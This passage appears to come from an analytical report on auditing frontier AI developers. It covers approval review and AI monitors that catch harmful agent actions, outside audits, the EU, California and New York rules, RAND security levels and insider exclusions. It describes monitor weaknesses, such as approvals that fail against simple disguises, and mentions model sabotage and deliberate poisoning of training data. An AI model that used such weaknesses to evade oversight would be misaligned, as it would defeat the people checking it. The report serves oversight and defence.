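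Neither sample shows whether the approver read the request. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes this problem with its coding tool, which asks staff to approve many commands before running them. The company considers this review weak even against simple disguises, probably because almost every command is harmless and staff stop being careful. An auditor who checked only for recorded approval would have found nothing wrong. Auditors would learn more by interviewing approvers about the previous week's requests or by sending them test requests.

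The same arithmetic is useful for judging detectors. In one test in that report, an AI supervisor caught all five real transcripts that researchers had edited to include harmful actions by an AI agent. A supervisor that catches only 55 per cent of such cases would still catch all five about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). In a much larger test with less realistic material, the same AI supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 synthetic cases.

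### Reporting failures and checking the repair

Auditors normally show a draft report to the managers responsible, who can correct factual errors, and then send the board a version that those managers cannot edit. The report should state the cause of each failure, who will fix it and by when. An engineer can repair a software fault that let permissions outlive their expiry dates, but the board has to deal with a director who told staff to ignore those dates. If a failure looks deliberate, the auditors should take it to investigators before showing anyone a draft, since the manager who would receive it may be involved.

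After the deadline for a repair, the auditors draw a new sample from cases since the repair. Managers at Barings had still not acted on their auditors' advice about Nick Leeson when the bank failed. If the board saw a list of overdue repairs at every meeting, such a delay would be harder to miss.

Internal auditors depend on the company for their careers, and few people understand both auditing and AI training. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Auditors who can read everything are also insiders, so the paper discusses tiered access, time limits, and secure rooms for the most sensitive material.

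### What outside auditors add

Outside auditors don't depend on a developer's chief executive for promotion, and they can compare developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. The audits would cover the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how its managers make safety decisions.

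Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the organisation more broadly. This is the near-term goal they set for the leading developers. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company itself, and they say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An outside audit today could therefore expose an engineer whom management also wants to catch, but it offers much less protection against executives who control what the auditors see.

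The proposed access includes model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and records of how the company allocates computing power. The computing records could be especially useful. Suppose a developer's chips ran for a total of 100 million hours in a quarter, but its registered projects account for only 97 million. Failed jobs may explain the other 3 million, but someone has to verify that. An auditor who could test only the finished product would not be able to detect the discrepancy.

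There is some evidence that outsiders can find weaknesses in a developer's safeguards. An employee of the evaluator METR spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August.

Such audits can create a conflict of interest when the developer pays the auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding debts, and Congress then created a public board to oversee company auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, along with disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors.

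For now, much of this is voluntary. Anthropic's trustees can request an outside review of its risk reports, but thezvi notes that they had not requested one for the August 2026 edition.

### What the law requires

| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Insiders and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use; the Commission gained power to enforce the underlying AI Act duties in August 2026 | Appendix 4.4 requires protection against insider threats, including sabotage by models |
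| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a plan covering risks from internal use and the security of unreleased weights |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 | Substantially the same as California's |

The European code has the most specific duty, but it binds only companies that sign it. Other companies must find another way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must also describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office, according to Delaney and colleagues. The code requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking whether their risk management works, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. Internal audit could do this checking, but the code lets each company decide who does it.

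SB 53 requires a developer's plan to address the theft or alteration of unreleased weights by "internal or external parties". But as Delaney and colleagues point out, neither SB 53 nor RAISE sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer that promised approval by one person and obtained it would comply, while one that promised approval by two people and obtained only one would not. The law could therefore punish the more careful company, and it gives lawyers a reason to keep promises vague.

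A company can also change its plan. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses under the first version of its safety policy, including a round of model tests that finished three days after a three-month deadline. The new version extended the interval to six months, which the company said would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The change may well have been sensible, but if a law requires only that a company follow its own plan, a company that misses a deadline can extend it, and the same delay would no longer be a breach.

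These laws give auditors a public commitment to check a developer against, and SB 53 forbids materially false statements about whether the developer is keeping it. The laws are weaker on incidents. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. An insider could therefore copy a model without triggering the duty to report.

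In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed stronger federal rules that would require developers to publish their test results and answer to a government agency with the authority to act on them.

### RAND's levels as a yardstick

The research organisation RAND offers a more demanding comparison than a company's own plan. In 2024 it defined five levels of security for model weights, according to the attackers that each should withstand:

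| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making a modest effort |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) defines Security Level 3 as 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack. RAND expects that a developer could introduce them in stages within 6 to 12 months. An auditor can check a list of controls much more easily than a promise to be "highly protected". But having all 262 would not prove that they work, so the auditor would still need to test a sample of them and simulate attacks.

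### What developers promise about insiders

Anthropic said in its February 2026 report that its security standard excludes sophisticated insiders because defending against them would require more investment than it had yet made. The August report kept the exclusion. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard. Both reports list the same ten kinds of control, including two-person approval and limits on outgoing data. Anthropic marked a redaction on only one of the ten in February, but in August it withheld caveats on six without identifying them.

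Unlike the February report, the August report also includes a separate assessment of misalignment that someone causes deliberately, for example by poisoning training data. Anthropic rates this risk as low.

Anthropic claims less protection against insiders than RAND's third security level is meant to provide. Yet it recommends the fourth level for the whole industry, as thezvi notes.

OpenAI's framework sounds broader. Delaney and colleagues quote its requirement that safeguards withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". The requirement doesn't specify how much access such an insider might have, so it would be difficult to show that OpenAI had broken it. The passage they quote from Google DeepMind's framework concerns a different danger, models that undermine human control during internal use. Anthropic's exclusion is uncomfortable to read, but an auditor can learn more from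 it about what to test.

Even the scope of that exclusion is unclear, because it depends on access to "systems that process model weights". Many of those systems are in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and other companies. After the policy was revised in 2025, an outside critic publicly argued that this wording could cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while most readers would assume 50 to 100. An Anthropic employee replied that he had understood it to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves, most of them inside the company, and could not explain the wording.

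The answer determines whom Anthropic has to stop to meet the standard. If cloud companies' staff count as sophisticated insiders, the standard excludes a large group, some of whom work for Anthropic's competitors. Otherwise, Anthropic is promising to protect the weights from people who can reach the machines. The employee believed Anthropic was making that promise. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own operators cannot read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in this claim. The critic doubted that such designs would withstand a skilled team with unlimited physical access to the hardware.

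Anthropic reused the wording in February 2026. It could settle much of the argument by publishing how many of its own staff, and how many of other companies' staff, meet the definition.

### Publishing safeguards without helping insiders

An insider could also use a full account of a developer's safeguards to find the gaps in them. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend that developers put their evidence about insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, and publish a summary of the risks from AI misbehaviour. Anthropic already withholds some details of weaknesses in its monitoring from the public version of its report, partly to keep them out of search engines and training data.

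Redaction is less effective against insiders than against strangers, because staff may know about a gap in safeguards from their daily work. It can also hide embarrassing failures as well as dangerous details, and outsiders cannot tell which has been removed. SB 53 allows developers to redact published documents but requires them to describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

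A confidential annex deals with part of this problem if the regulator can keep it secure and has staff who can understand it. The regulator would still be reading the company's own account, but an outside auditor could check that account against the logs and tell the regulator what was left out. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic plans to give external reviewers unredacted or minimally redacted copies of its risk reports and let them criticise its reasoning publicly.

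Some facts seem safe to publish: how many people can reach the weights, when the approval system was last audited, how many repairs are overdue, and whether the auditors received everything they asked for. An insider would learn very little from these facts, but a board or a customer could learn a lot, especially if the auditors did not receive everything they asked for.
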